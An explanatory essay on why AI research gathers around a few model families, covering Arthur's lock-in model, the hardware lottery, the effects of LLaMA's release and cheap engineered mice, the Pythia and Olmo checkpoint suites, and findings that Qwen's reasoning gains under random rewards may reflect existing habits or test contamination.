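In comparison, reviewing and software alike, every researcher who uses a model leaves behind results or code that make it more useful to the next. Economists call this increasing returns, and the standard account of its effects is Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. The article grew out of a working paper that Arthur wrote at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). According to IIASA, getting from working paper to article took six years and 14 rewrites because the argument was so foreign to the economics of the time.

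In Arthur's model, people arrive one after another, and each has to choose one of two technologies. The payoff from a technology has two parts: its merit for that person, and a benefit for each earlier adopter. If m is the merit, b the benefit per adopter and n the number of earlier adopters, then

payoff = m + b × n

Some people find the first technology better suited to them, and others the second. Someone who prefers the second will nevertheless choose the first if

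m₁ + b × n₁ > m₂ + b × n₂

or, after rearranging,

n₁ − n₂ > (m₂ − m₁) ÷ b

The left side is the first technology's lead in adopters. The right side is the difference in merit, as this person sees it, divided by the benefit per adopter. Once the lead passes that threshold, even people who would otherwise prefer the second technology choose the first. Their choices extend the lead, so later adopters have no reason to choose differently, a situation Arthur calls lock-in.

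Before lock-in, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, depending on which type of person comes next. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical treatment of the article, describes this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers. If both types are equally common, the lead is certain to reach one barrier eventually, but nobody can predict which. An early run of luck can decide the outcome, and the winner may be the worse technology. Popularity is therefore poor evidence of quality wherever returns increase, and the transformer's large share of research doesn't show whether it is the best design.

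How much luck matters depends on the size of the threshold. Suppose that 51% of arrivals prefer the first technology, that everyone sees a merit difference of 2, and that each adopter adds 0.01 to a technology's value for later arrivals. The threshold is then a lead of 200. Building that lead takes so many arrivals that the slight majority almost always prevails, and the first technology wins about 99.97% of the time. If each adopter adds 0.2, the threshold falls to a lead of 10, and the first technology wins only about 61% of the time. So a well-timed release can settle a default only if the usefulness each early user adds for others is large relative to how much people care about differences in merit.

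### Why a new family succeeds more easily than a new architecture

To apply the model to research, suppose researchers already use an AI model, the incumbent, with a merit of 10. Earlier users have left behind 1,000 tools and published baselines, each worth 0.01 to the next researcher, so the incumbent's total payoff is 10 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 20. A rival with a merit of 12 and no tools or baselines is the better model, but a researcher who chooses it gets only 12.

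The rival needs another 8 to match the incumbent, and slightly more to win. It can gain that 8 with 800 tools and baselines of its own, or if researchers can use 80% of the incumbent's 1,000 with it.

| Rival's merit | Tools and baselines it needs to match a payoff of 20 | Share of the incumbent's that would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 12 | 800 | 80% |
| 15 | 500 | 50% |
| 20 | None | 0% |

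A rival with a merit of 12 wins only if it gets to within 200 tools of the incumbent. While its supporters build their 800 tools, other researchers keep adding to the incumbent's 1,000, so the number the rival needs keeps rising.

This helps explain how Qwen could overtake Llama within about two years. Both are transformers with similar designs, so software that loads, fine-tunes or compresses one can usually do the same for the other after small changes. If 95% of the incumbent's tools work with the rival, the rival's payoff is 12 + 9.5 = 21.5, and researchers switch. Any merit above 10.5 would be enough, so a modest improvement can change the default between families that share an architecture.

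A new architecture gets much less help from existing tools. Many tools assume that a model has attention layers in the usual places, and researchers who work with hybrid models have run into this problem. If only 30% of the tools carry over, the better model's payoff is 12 + 3 = 15, and it needs another 500 tools before anyone has a selfish reason to choose it. Somebody has to build those tools while few people would use them.

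Some results and tools don't transfer even between similar model families. Results that earlier papers reported for Llama aren't direct evidence about Qwen, and a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, works properly only on the model it was trained for. This may partly explain why Llama still appeared in about two fifths of comparison papers a year after Meta's last Llama release.

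A developer with a new architecture can thus compete by making the model better or by making it compatible with more of what researchers already have. Railways illustrate the value of compatibility. *Path Dependence*, an article on the idea in economic history, explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. An engineer with a better locomotive would therefore do well to build it for the existing track.

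Arthur's original 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, also considers what a government could do for a technology that has fallen behind. A small subsidy changes nothing, while a large one can drive out the leader rather than balance the two. In the example, a subsidy of 7 raises the rival's payoff to 19, and everybody stays with the incumbent. A subsidy of 9 raises it to 21, and everybody switches. If research works like this, a half-hearted attempt to promote a new architecture could waste almost all the money spent on it.

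Research differs from Arthur's model in ways that mostly make change easier. Arthur assumed that people keep whatever they choose, but researchers can choose again with every paper. They can also use several models at once, as 60% of the papers in Dunivin's collection did. Tools and baselines lose value as a model ages, so the incumbent's 1,000 may be worth only 6 instead of 10 after a few years. Arthur found that two technologies can share a market if the benefit of extra adopters eventually levels off. This leveling off is plausible for software, since a model's third fine-tuning library adds much less than its first.

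Arthur also left out technologies that have an owner who can set the price or promote them. Alibaba and Meta both do this, and they can write the first few hundred tools themselves instead of waiting for users. Nobody has measured what a tool or a baseline is worth to a researcher, so the model can't predict how good a new architecture would have to be for researchers to adopt it. But it does give a reason to expect that the share of existing tools that work with the architecture will matter as much as the architecture's quality.

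### The hardware lottery

Arthur's model takes each technology's merit as given, but in AI research an idea's apparent merit depends heavily on the machines people test it on. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) coined its title term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had worked out most of the necessary methods, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight, and the convolutional network, a design well suited to images. The field did not widely accept deep networks as promising until decades later. Training a deep network requires an enormous number of simple multiplications, preferably all at once. Ordinary processors were good at long sequences of varied instructions, but had to move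 all their data through one narrow channel to memory.

Engineers designed graphics processors for games and animation, but researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, two languages that were well suited to systems of logical rules but awkward for writing neural networks. Hooker argues that rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the languages and machines of the time so well.

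It is hard to know how much of the delay hardware caused. Hooker acknowledges that nobody can rerun history with different machines. The large collections of labelled images that deep networks needed also became available at about the same time as graphics processors. The cat experiment is still strong evidence for the narrower point that the same idea can look prohibitively expensive on one machine and practical on another.

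Hooker's more recent example is capsule networks, an architecture that researchers proposed in 2017 to fix weaknesses of ordinary image networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors and Google's AI chips, because they used unusual operations. This made it hard for researchers to find out whether capsule networks would have been better at a large scale.

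In the worked example, a mismatch with hardware lowers the merit that researchers observe. A design that would have a merit of 12 on suitable chips but only 8 on the chips people own needs 1,200 tools to match the incumbent. Even if all 1,000 of the incumbent's tools worked with it, its payoff would be only 18, so neither good software support nor releasing the weights would be enough for it to match the incumbent.

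This is a practical concern for at least one design that might be easier to align, the weight-sparse transformer, whose internal circuits are small enough to read. Its zero weights are scattered irregularly, and Hooker noted that the chips of 2020 could not take advantage of zeros arranged that way. Hooker expected chip designers to improve support for networks with irregular zeros, and some had already started.

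Chips change slowly, though. According to Hooker, a new one typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, and it makes economic sense only if its intended use lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for operations they are confident people will still want. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the concern to the transformer, warning that if manufacturers optimise their chips for it, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one word after another. The paper does not measure how much research this effect has prevented.

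Researchers also have some influence on which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write software and algorithms for new kinds of hardware before these become common. The methods will then be ready, and manufacturers will have a reason to build the hardware because a market for it will already exist. A group that wanted to promote a sparse design could follow this advice by publishing fast code for sparse networks with its models.

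### What happened after LLaMA's release

The reasons above explain why researchers might gather around an available model, but it is harder to establish whether releasing the model changes what they do. Companies tend to release language models when interest in them is already growing, so research would probably increase after a release even if the release had no effect.

Habibi tried to separate the two by studying Meta's release of the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The study uses data from GitHub, the website where most programmers store and share code. It compares about 6,400 researchers who had contributed code for papers on language models with about 4,800 people who had contributed to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. Habibi left out Meta's employees and counted everyone else's weekly contributions, which are mostly changes to code. Anything that made all programmers busier that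 spring should affect both groups, so the estimate is the difference between how much each group's contributions changed after the release. This method is called difference-in-differences.

In the main estimate, the language-model researchers' activity rose by about 120% more than the other group's after the release. The figure was 135% for academics and 89% for researchers in industry. Estimates range from 40% to 140% across different methods and periods. Changes to publicly visible code rose by 37%, mainly because of academics. The estimate for industry was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

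Habibi calculated these percentages relative to each person's own earlier average, so a rise from one contribution a week to two counts as much as a rise from 20 to 40. In absolute terms, the increase was about 0.8 contributions a week per researcher.

The timing partly supports the idea that LLaMA caused the change in activity. Activity fell sharply in the first week, which Habibi attributes to researchers trying out the model instead of continuing with their existing projects. It then climbed for several weeks before levelling off. But language-model researchers' activity had already been rising moderately relative to the other group's before the release. The estimates hardly changed when Habibi allowed for this, first by adding a separate trend for each group and then by using a method that can handle less regular trends.

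GPT-4 is harder to rule out as an explanation, because OpenAI released it only 18 days later, on 14 March. Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data that stopped just before that date. The increase was smaller but still clear, and activity didn't visibly jump when GPT-4 came out. Deadlines for major conferences don't seem to explain the pattern either. Only one, on 17 May, fell within the weeks after the release, and activity was just as high the following week.

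The way Habibi chose the researchers may introduce another bias. The list of papers came from a January 2024 snapshot of a database, so it probably includes people who count as language-model researchers because of papers they wrote later in 2023. These people would have become more active that spring anyway, because they were writing the code for those papers. This could exaggerate the effect, and the checks for earlier trends and for GPT-4 would not remove this bias.

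Habibi's study has no direct data on who used LLaMA, and early 2023 was an unusually busy time for the whole field. Habibi therefore avoids strong causal claims, takes the findings as a sign that a release can stimulate research, and does not treat the percentages as a precise measure of LLaMA's effect.

Even if LLaMA caused the whole increase, it is only an increase in the number of code contributions, which doesn't show which model people were working on or what they were trying to find out. Researchers might have dropped other open models for LLaMA or added it to what they were already doing. The study also doesn't show whether their questions became more or less varied.

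### What happened when engineered mice became cheap

Better evidence about the direction and diversity of research comes from biology. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied what biologists did when certain laboratory mice suddenly became easier to get. The mice resemble open-weight models in that most laboratories preferred to use a strain somebody else had made, because developing a new one took at least 18 months and considerable skill.

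By the 1990s, biologists had several ways to alter a mouse's genes, and the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of them. The Onco method inserts a gene that makes the mouse prone to a disease such as cancer. The Cre-lox method can switch off a gene in one organ or tissue. To use mice made with either method, a university was supposed to sign a licence that required annual reports to DuPont, limited how colleagues could exchange mice, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any resulting product. The University of Utah held the patent on a third method, which produces "knock-out" mice by deleting a gene, but never enforced it.

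The US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and on Onco mice in July 1999. Academics could then get both from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a researcher only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee. Nothing changed for knock-out mice, so they could serve as a comparison.

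Each new mouse strain has a scientific paper describing it, which biologists normally cite when they use the mouse. The detailed results are in an earlier version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009). It covers 2,171 such papers and the 432,083 citations they received up to 2006. Of these, 130 described Cre-lox or Onco mice, and the rest described knock-out mice or mice with natural mutations.

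Annual citations to the affected papers rose by 30% relative to the others after the agreements, with two years allowed for new work to be published. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. Murray and colleagues sorted the citations by whether the author, institution, topic or journal had a previous connection with the same mouse.

| Feature of the citing papers | Change among those already connected with the mouse | Change among those new to it |
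|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +13% (could be chance) | +38% |
| Institution | +13% (weak evidence) | +27% |
| Topic keywords | −8% (could be chance) | +26% |
| Journal | +20% | +38% |

Most of the growth therefore came from newcomers, and the research covered topics that nobody had studied with those mice before. The American Economic Association's account gives a plausible reason. A laboratory that has already paid for access will keep using a mouse for the kind of work it knows. Cheap access makes more difference to a laboratory with an odd idea, which won't pay a high price to try something that may lead nowhere.

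The kind of barrier also seems to have mattered. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain, and once they became available, citations from basic research journals more than doubled, while those from applied journals didn't change. The Jackson Laboratory already supplied Onco mice before the agreement, but anyone who developed a product with them risked a claim from DuPont. The growth for these mice was in applied research, which rose by 57%. The sample includes only 28 Cre-lox papers, so the exact size of the Cre-lox effect is doubtful, but the contrast suggests that access and licence terms can influence different kinds of research.

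This is stronger evidence than Habibi's. The agreements came after years of failed pressure on DuPont, so researchers had little chance to anticipate the date. Citations for the affected mice had not been growing noticeably faster beforehand, and the comparison group used very similar mice for very similar purposes.

The headline figures may still be too high. Murray and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the analysis, which allowed for a separate time trend for the affected mice. *Économie de la science* (Aghion, 2016), a set of lecture slides from the year the final article appeared, gives both sets of results. In the stricter version, total citations rose by about 15% at first and then by a further 5% a year. The initial increases for new authors and new keywords were 12% and 13%, small enough to be due to chance, but both also grew by about 5% a year afterwards. The pattern is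 the same, but the difference between newcomers and established users is much smaller.

In the final article, Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. This is evidence against a common objection to this kind of openness, that people will stop inventing things if they have to share them cheaply. But Murray and colleagues studied mostly academics, whose careers depend on publications. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model might respond differently.

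The finding about diversity concerns the variety of work done with each mouse. Murray and colleagues did not measure whether biologists as a whole came to use a wider or narrower range of mice, so the finding does not address the worry that researchers all study the same models. A popular release could attract many new people with new questions and still leave the field studying fewer models. Both may have happened with Llama, which researchers in medicine, law and linguistics could all fine-tune for their own purposes.

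Neither study tested whether a release can change the architecture that researchers work on. LLaMA was a transformer, like GPT-2 and most of the other models its users already knew, and much of their code needed only small changes. Biologists who ordered a Cre-lox mouse could keep it in the same cages and examine it with the same instruments as a knock-out mouse. Both releases removed an obstacle and let researchers reuse nearly everything they had. A release with a new architecture would remove the same obstacle, but far fewer of researchers' existing tools would work with it.

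## What did Pythia change?

In April 2023, five to six weeks after LLaMA's release, the non-profit research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models trained so that researchers could study how language models learn. The Pythia models were weaker than LLaMA, which had given researchers a stronger version of a kind of model they already had. Pythia is the clearest case of a developer designing a release around research, and other developers have since copied much of the idea.

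### Why EleutherAI releases models

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord that wanted to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. Biderman, who helps to run it, later said in a statement on a US Senate website that the founders thought OpenAI had hindered research on such models' capabilities, limitations and biases by not releasing GPT-3.

EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* also makes a safety argument, that some important safety research, especially on how models work inside, needs direct access to a large model. The group took seriously the possibility that the first AI powerful enough to transform society would be little more than a bigger transformer. It also thought that keeping large models secret protected hardly anyone after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had shown well-funded groups that they could build one too. This reasoning applies less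 to people who could never have paid to train their own. The group would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, however, because nobody could know what it might do.

EleutherAI had a good reason to keep Pythia's architecture ordinary. If the first dangerous AI was likely to be a transformer, safety researchers most needed to understand transformers.

Before Pythia, EleutherAI mostly supplied models. For a time in 2022, its GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest open-source language model. *The view from 30,000 feet*, the group's retrospective, says that EleutherAI wanted the models for research on interpretability, alignment and how large transformers learn, and had to build them first. As other organisations also began to release large models, EleutherAI shifted its effort to that research.

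### How the suite works

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained 16 models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text, and the other on a version without near-duplicate documents.

| Choice | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Eight sizes | To see how behaviour changes as models grow |
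| The same text in the same order for every size | To rule out the text as the cause of a difference between two sizes |
| Two versions of the text | To see what repeated documents do to a model |
| 154 checkpoints per model | To see when during training a behaviour appears |
| Software that rebuilds the exact training sequence | To find out which text a model had read by any checkpoint |
| The same amount of text per training step for every size | To keep checkpoints of different sizes comparable |

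The team trained each Pythia model for 143,000 steps, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. They saved the weights before training began, ten times in the first 512 steps, and then after every 1,000. This produced 154 checkpoints per model, far more than any other public suite in their comparison. EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo models had at least 30 each, but some of Meta's OPT models had only two.

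Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. They gave every Pythia model an internal layout that suits the largest models, although other researchers had advised against it for small ones. The small models performed about as well as OPT models of the same size. The team used only English text, partly because they could not judge the quality of multilingual collections and partly to stay close to common practice.

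One design choice was meant to make the models easier to examine. A language model uses one table of numbers to turn tokens into its internal format and another to turn the results back into tokens. Developers can save memory by using a single table for both, but the Pythia team kept two because earlier work suggested that this helps interpretability research. Otherwise, the architecture largely follows GPT-3's.

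### What researchers can learn from a training history

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is more likely to memorise text that it reads late in training. Some of the Pythia team expected this, because the model has had less time to blend later text into everything else it has learned. With only the final weights, a researcher can find out what a model recites but not when the model read it. Biderman and colleagues knew the order of the text, so they could test the idea directly:

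1. They took the first 64 tokens of each of the roughly 146 million sequences in the training run.
2. They gave the model the first 32 tokens, and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly.
3. They divided the sequences into groups, in the order in which the model had read them, and counted the memorised ones in each group.
4. They compared these counts with the counts they would expect if the rate of memorisation never changed.

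If the rate is constant, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual description of events that happen at random at a steady rate. With an average of λ memorised sequences per group, the chance that a group contains exactly k of them is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

For example, with an average of 2, about 14% of groups should contain none. If the average were 1 in the first half of training and 3 in the second, the overall average would still be 2, but about 21% would contain none. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted the constant rate very well, for both versions of the text. A developer therefore can't prevent memorisation by putting sensitive text at the beginning or end of training. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting it at the beginning anyway, so that the developer can notice a problem before training finishes. A small drift in the rate would be hard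 to detect this way, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect of order than against a slight one.

The second case study also needed the checkpoints. Earlier researchers had found that models do better at arithmetic with numbers that appear often in their training data, but nobody knew when in training this began. Biderman and colleagues tested each checkpoint on adding and multiplying pairs of numbers. For each first number from 0 to 99, they compared average accuracy across all second numbers with how often the first number had appeared in the training text up to that checkpoint. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. It was mostly absent in smaller models, but that absence may not mean much, because the smallest could hardly do the arithmetic. Even in the larger models, frequency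 may not be the whole cause, since small numbers are probably both more common in text and easier to add.

In the third study, the team tested whether the pronouns in the training data cause a model's gender stereotypes. They went back to a late checkpoint of four of the models and repeated the last 7% of training on the same text, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%. Comparing two models trained on different collections of text would not have answered the question, because the collections would differ in many other ways.

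On WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model links to which occupation, the change made every model less stereotyped. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Scores on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, also fell, but they were noisy. The models remained almost as good at predicting ordinary text. This is the most informative of the three experiments, because it can show that the pronouns caused the drop in stereotyping. It also takes the most computing power to repeat, because the researcher has to train the model and not just run it.

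### Later work with the checkpoints

One weakness of the memorisation result is that a model may complete a sentence correctly because the sentence is predictable or appears elsewhere, not because it has memorised that particular copy. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) addressed this by defining memorisation as how much better a model predicts a text than it would have without training on it. Pythia's records give the step at which the model was trained on each batch, and the checkpoints show how the effect of that batch changes afterwards. The effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and researchers could predict it in a large model from smaller ones.

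This is in slight tension with the constant rate that Biderman and colleagues found. If the effect of training on a text fades, a model should retain the most recent text best. But the two studies measure different things, and word-for-word recitation may be too strict a test to detect gradual fading.

Tigges and colleagues (2024) used the checkpoints to study circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular operation inside a model. They found that several circuits form at about the same point in training, after 2 to 10 billion tokens, in models of different sizes. Some of these circuits do simple things, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text.

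All these studies relied on a single training run for each model. A starting number called the seed determines a run's initial random weights and the random order in which it reads the text, so a finding from one seed might not hold for another. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the five smallest sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, which produced 45 new runs and about 7,000 more checkpoints. The two smallest sizes were late additions that EleutherAI made in November 2023 because some researchers had asked for them, according to the copy of the project's change log on Ecosyste.ms.

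Models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time. But two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training error and unusual final scores. The team could not afford to repeat the runs at larger sizes, so it is unclear whether such failures become more common as models grow.

Runs with similar total scores also differed on many individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. At the end of training, it was about 0.5. If two runs would agree on a quarter of the answers by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they actually agree on about 62%. A researcher who studies why a small model got a particular question right may therefore be explaining something that happened by chance in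 one run.

Gender bias scores varied a lot between runs, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute mainly to unreliable tests. One of these tests was CrowS-Pairs, so the CrowS-Pairs results from the original pronoun experiment now look weak. The researchers did not repeat the WinoBias test, where the original effect was clearer and appeared at every model size.

### Where Pythia is dated

Pythia's models are now much more dated than its method. The technical report *Olmicro* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists four limits of the models. Even the largest does no better than chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and solves fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems in a test called GSM8K. The models can read only 2,048 tokens at a time. They are standard transformers, while some newer families, including recent Qwen models, combine attention with other kinds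 of layer. They also went through only one stage of training.

Checkpoints can show when a model acquires an ability only if the model eventually acquires it. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines how models learn to follow what a character in a story mistakenly believes. The study mainly used Ai2's OLMo 2, because its 13-billion-parameter version was among the best of 41 open-weight models at this task and came with checkpoints. It kept Pythia as a comparison because Pythia was trained on only about a tenth as much text. The comparison is useful, but it can't isolate the effect of the amount of text, because the two families also differ in the kind of text they were trained on and in details of their design.

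### From checkpoints to the whole training history

Ai2's Olmo 3, from November 2025, extends the idea to the later stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues released what they call the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software needed to make or change the model. It includes the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model.

If Olmo 3's reasoning model shows an odd behavior, a researcher can test for it in the base model and in a checkpoint from each later training stage, find the stage where it begins, and then search that stage's data. Researchers can't do this with Pythia, because its training stopped where Olmo 3's later stages begin.

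Continuing training from a released checkpoint can still be expensive. Straight after releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days using 224 processors, which would cost about $226,000 at two dollars per processor-hour. Olmo 3 also comes in only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, so it is poorly suited to studying how behaviour changes with scale.

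A complete record also lets outsiders check that they have copied a training run correctly. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained the smaller Olmo 3 from scratch, through its first two stages, to test Google's software and chips rather than to study how models learn. They chose Olmo 3 partly because Ai2 had published everything, and they confirmed that their copy matched the original on data neither model had trained on.

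On 30 November 2026 Ai2 began a week of four releases with Olmicro, five small models that it presents as a successor to Pythia. *Introducing Olmicro* says that researchers had asked for small open models they could study on modest hardware. Good small models already existed, but most came without their training data or checkpoints. Some, such as the small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, had also learned from a larger model, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of their own size.

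| | Pythia (April 2023) | Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Olmicro (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 million to 12 billion | 7 and 32 billion | 275 million to 2.7 billion |
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer | Hybrid, with attention in one layer of every five |
| Pre-training text | 300 billion tokens for every size | 5.9 trillion tokens | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, rising with size |
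| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | About 65,000 tokens | About 64,000 tokens |
| Stages published | Pre-training | Every stage, including reinforcement learning | Three stages of base-model training |

Ai2 released 1,707 Olmicro checkpoints. The training method starts afresh at each stage, so a researcher can take any checkpoint from pre-training and try a different second stage on it. Training the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, so some university groups could repeat the whole run. The largest model takes about a week on 16 such machines. The largest model scores about the same as SmolLM3, which is a similar size and was trained on twice as much text, but it does worse at mathematics and code than some others of its size.

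Olmicro lacks one of Pythia's controls. Every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, whereas larger Olmicro models were trained on more. Olmicro's approach is closer to how companies train models, and a trend fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average score to within 0.3 points. But a difference between two finished Olmicro models could come from their size or from the extra text.

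Other developers have taken up the practice. On 2 December the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B with its checkpoints, code and training logs. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) reported that the data for the final phase of training had yet to be released.

### Did researchers use Pythia for what it was built for?

EleutherAI slightly overstates Pythia's effect when it says that Pythia "made training itself a subject of study". In 2021 researchers at Stanford had released ten training runs of GPT-2 with 600 checkpoints each, and others had studied training with models they kept private. But the Stanford models came in only two sizes. Pythia added a wide range of sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, and researchers needed this for the studies of memorisation and circuits.

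Some researchers use Pythia without its earlier checkpoints. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) used only the final checkpoints of two small Pythia models, alongside GPT-2, and could have used almost any small transformer instead. EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads across all its models, but that figure can't show how many people wanted Pythia's earlier checkpoints. PolyPythias did depend on Pythia's design, but three of its researchers had also worked on Pythia, so it is weak evidence that outsiders adopted it.

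The individual studies show that Pythia made new questions answerable, although it was never near the top of the counts of research papers by Dong and colleagues or by Dunivin. The studies do not show how often researchers asked those questions. Researchers were still using Pythia in October 2026. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) follows how models pick up features of language during training, and includes Pythia alongside OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the Stanford GPT-2 models. People who study training seem to have used newer suites alongside Pythia more often than they have abandoned it.

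All the models in that study are transformers, as are those in the other studies that used Pythia. This is expected, since Pythia's makers deliberately copied common practice, so it can't show whether a suite built around another architecture would have drawn researchers towards that architecture. Olmicro is a better test. Ai2 chose a hybrid partly because an earlier model, Olmo Hybrid, had learned more than a pure transformer from the same amount of text. Anyone who uses Olmicro for its checkpoints will be studying a hybrid, whether or not they care about architecture.

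## What goes wrong when a field studies one family of models?

When thousands of researchers use the same models, they may mistake a quirk of those models for a fact about language models in general. The clearest case involves Qwen models. By 2025, open research on improving mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning usually started from them, especially from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter version specialised in mathematics.

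### Random rewards that worked

In this kind of training, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The most popular algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times, often 16, and compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

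In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with worse and worse substitutes and kept everything else the same. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself had given most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
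| An answer labelled as wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (each answer had a 50% chance) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip was thus almost three quarters as effective as rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues then tried the same rewards on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when correct answers were rewarded, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse when rewards were random or given for wrong answers.

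The team reran two recently published methods from other researchers. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer to the test questions, and the other trains it on a single example. Both also worked well on Qwen but often failed on the other model families.

### Why Qwen improved

Shao and colleagues suggested that the training brought out a habit Qwen already had. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right 61% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 95%.

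To test whether the code caused the improvement, the team made each model begin its answer by saying that it would use Python. This alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by almost 22. In another experiment, they withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. The gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, but rewarding wrong answers still raised scores on MATH-500, so the habit of writing code can't be the whole explanation.

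According to the revised abstract of February 2026, random rewards can strengthen a useful habit because of clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one round of training can change the probability of a token. Without clipping, the effects of random rewards should cancel out, because they favour right and wrong answers equally often. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit never applies. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and random training can gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

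Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and scores often rose when they turned it off. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable improvement without clipping, but they had also found that scores in those runs rose or fell largely by chance, so a handful of runs from either group can't settle the question.

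### Had Qwen seen the test?

A simpler explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
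| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. The contrast between old and new tests is strong evidence of contamination, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before the new questions were written. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025 fit this. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

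Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems by computer and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding the opposite of the right answer quickly ruined the model. They concluded that contamination was the main cause. But unlike MATH-500, the new problems were long calculations with many decimal places. Qwen almost never got one exactly right, so the team had to give partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might have failed because Qwen had no strong habit on these problems for them to bring out.
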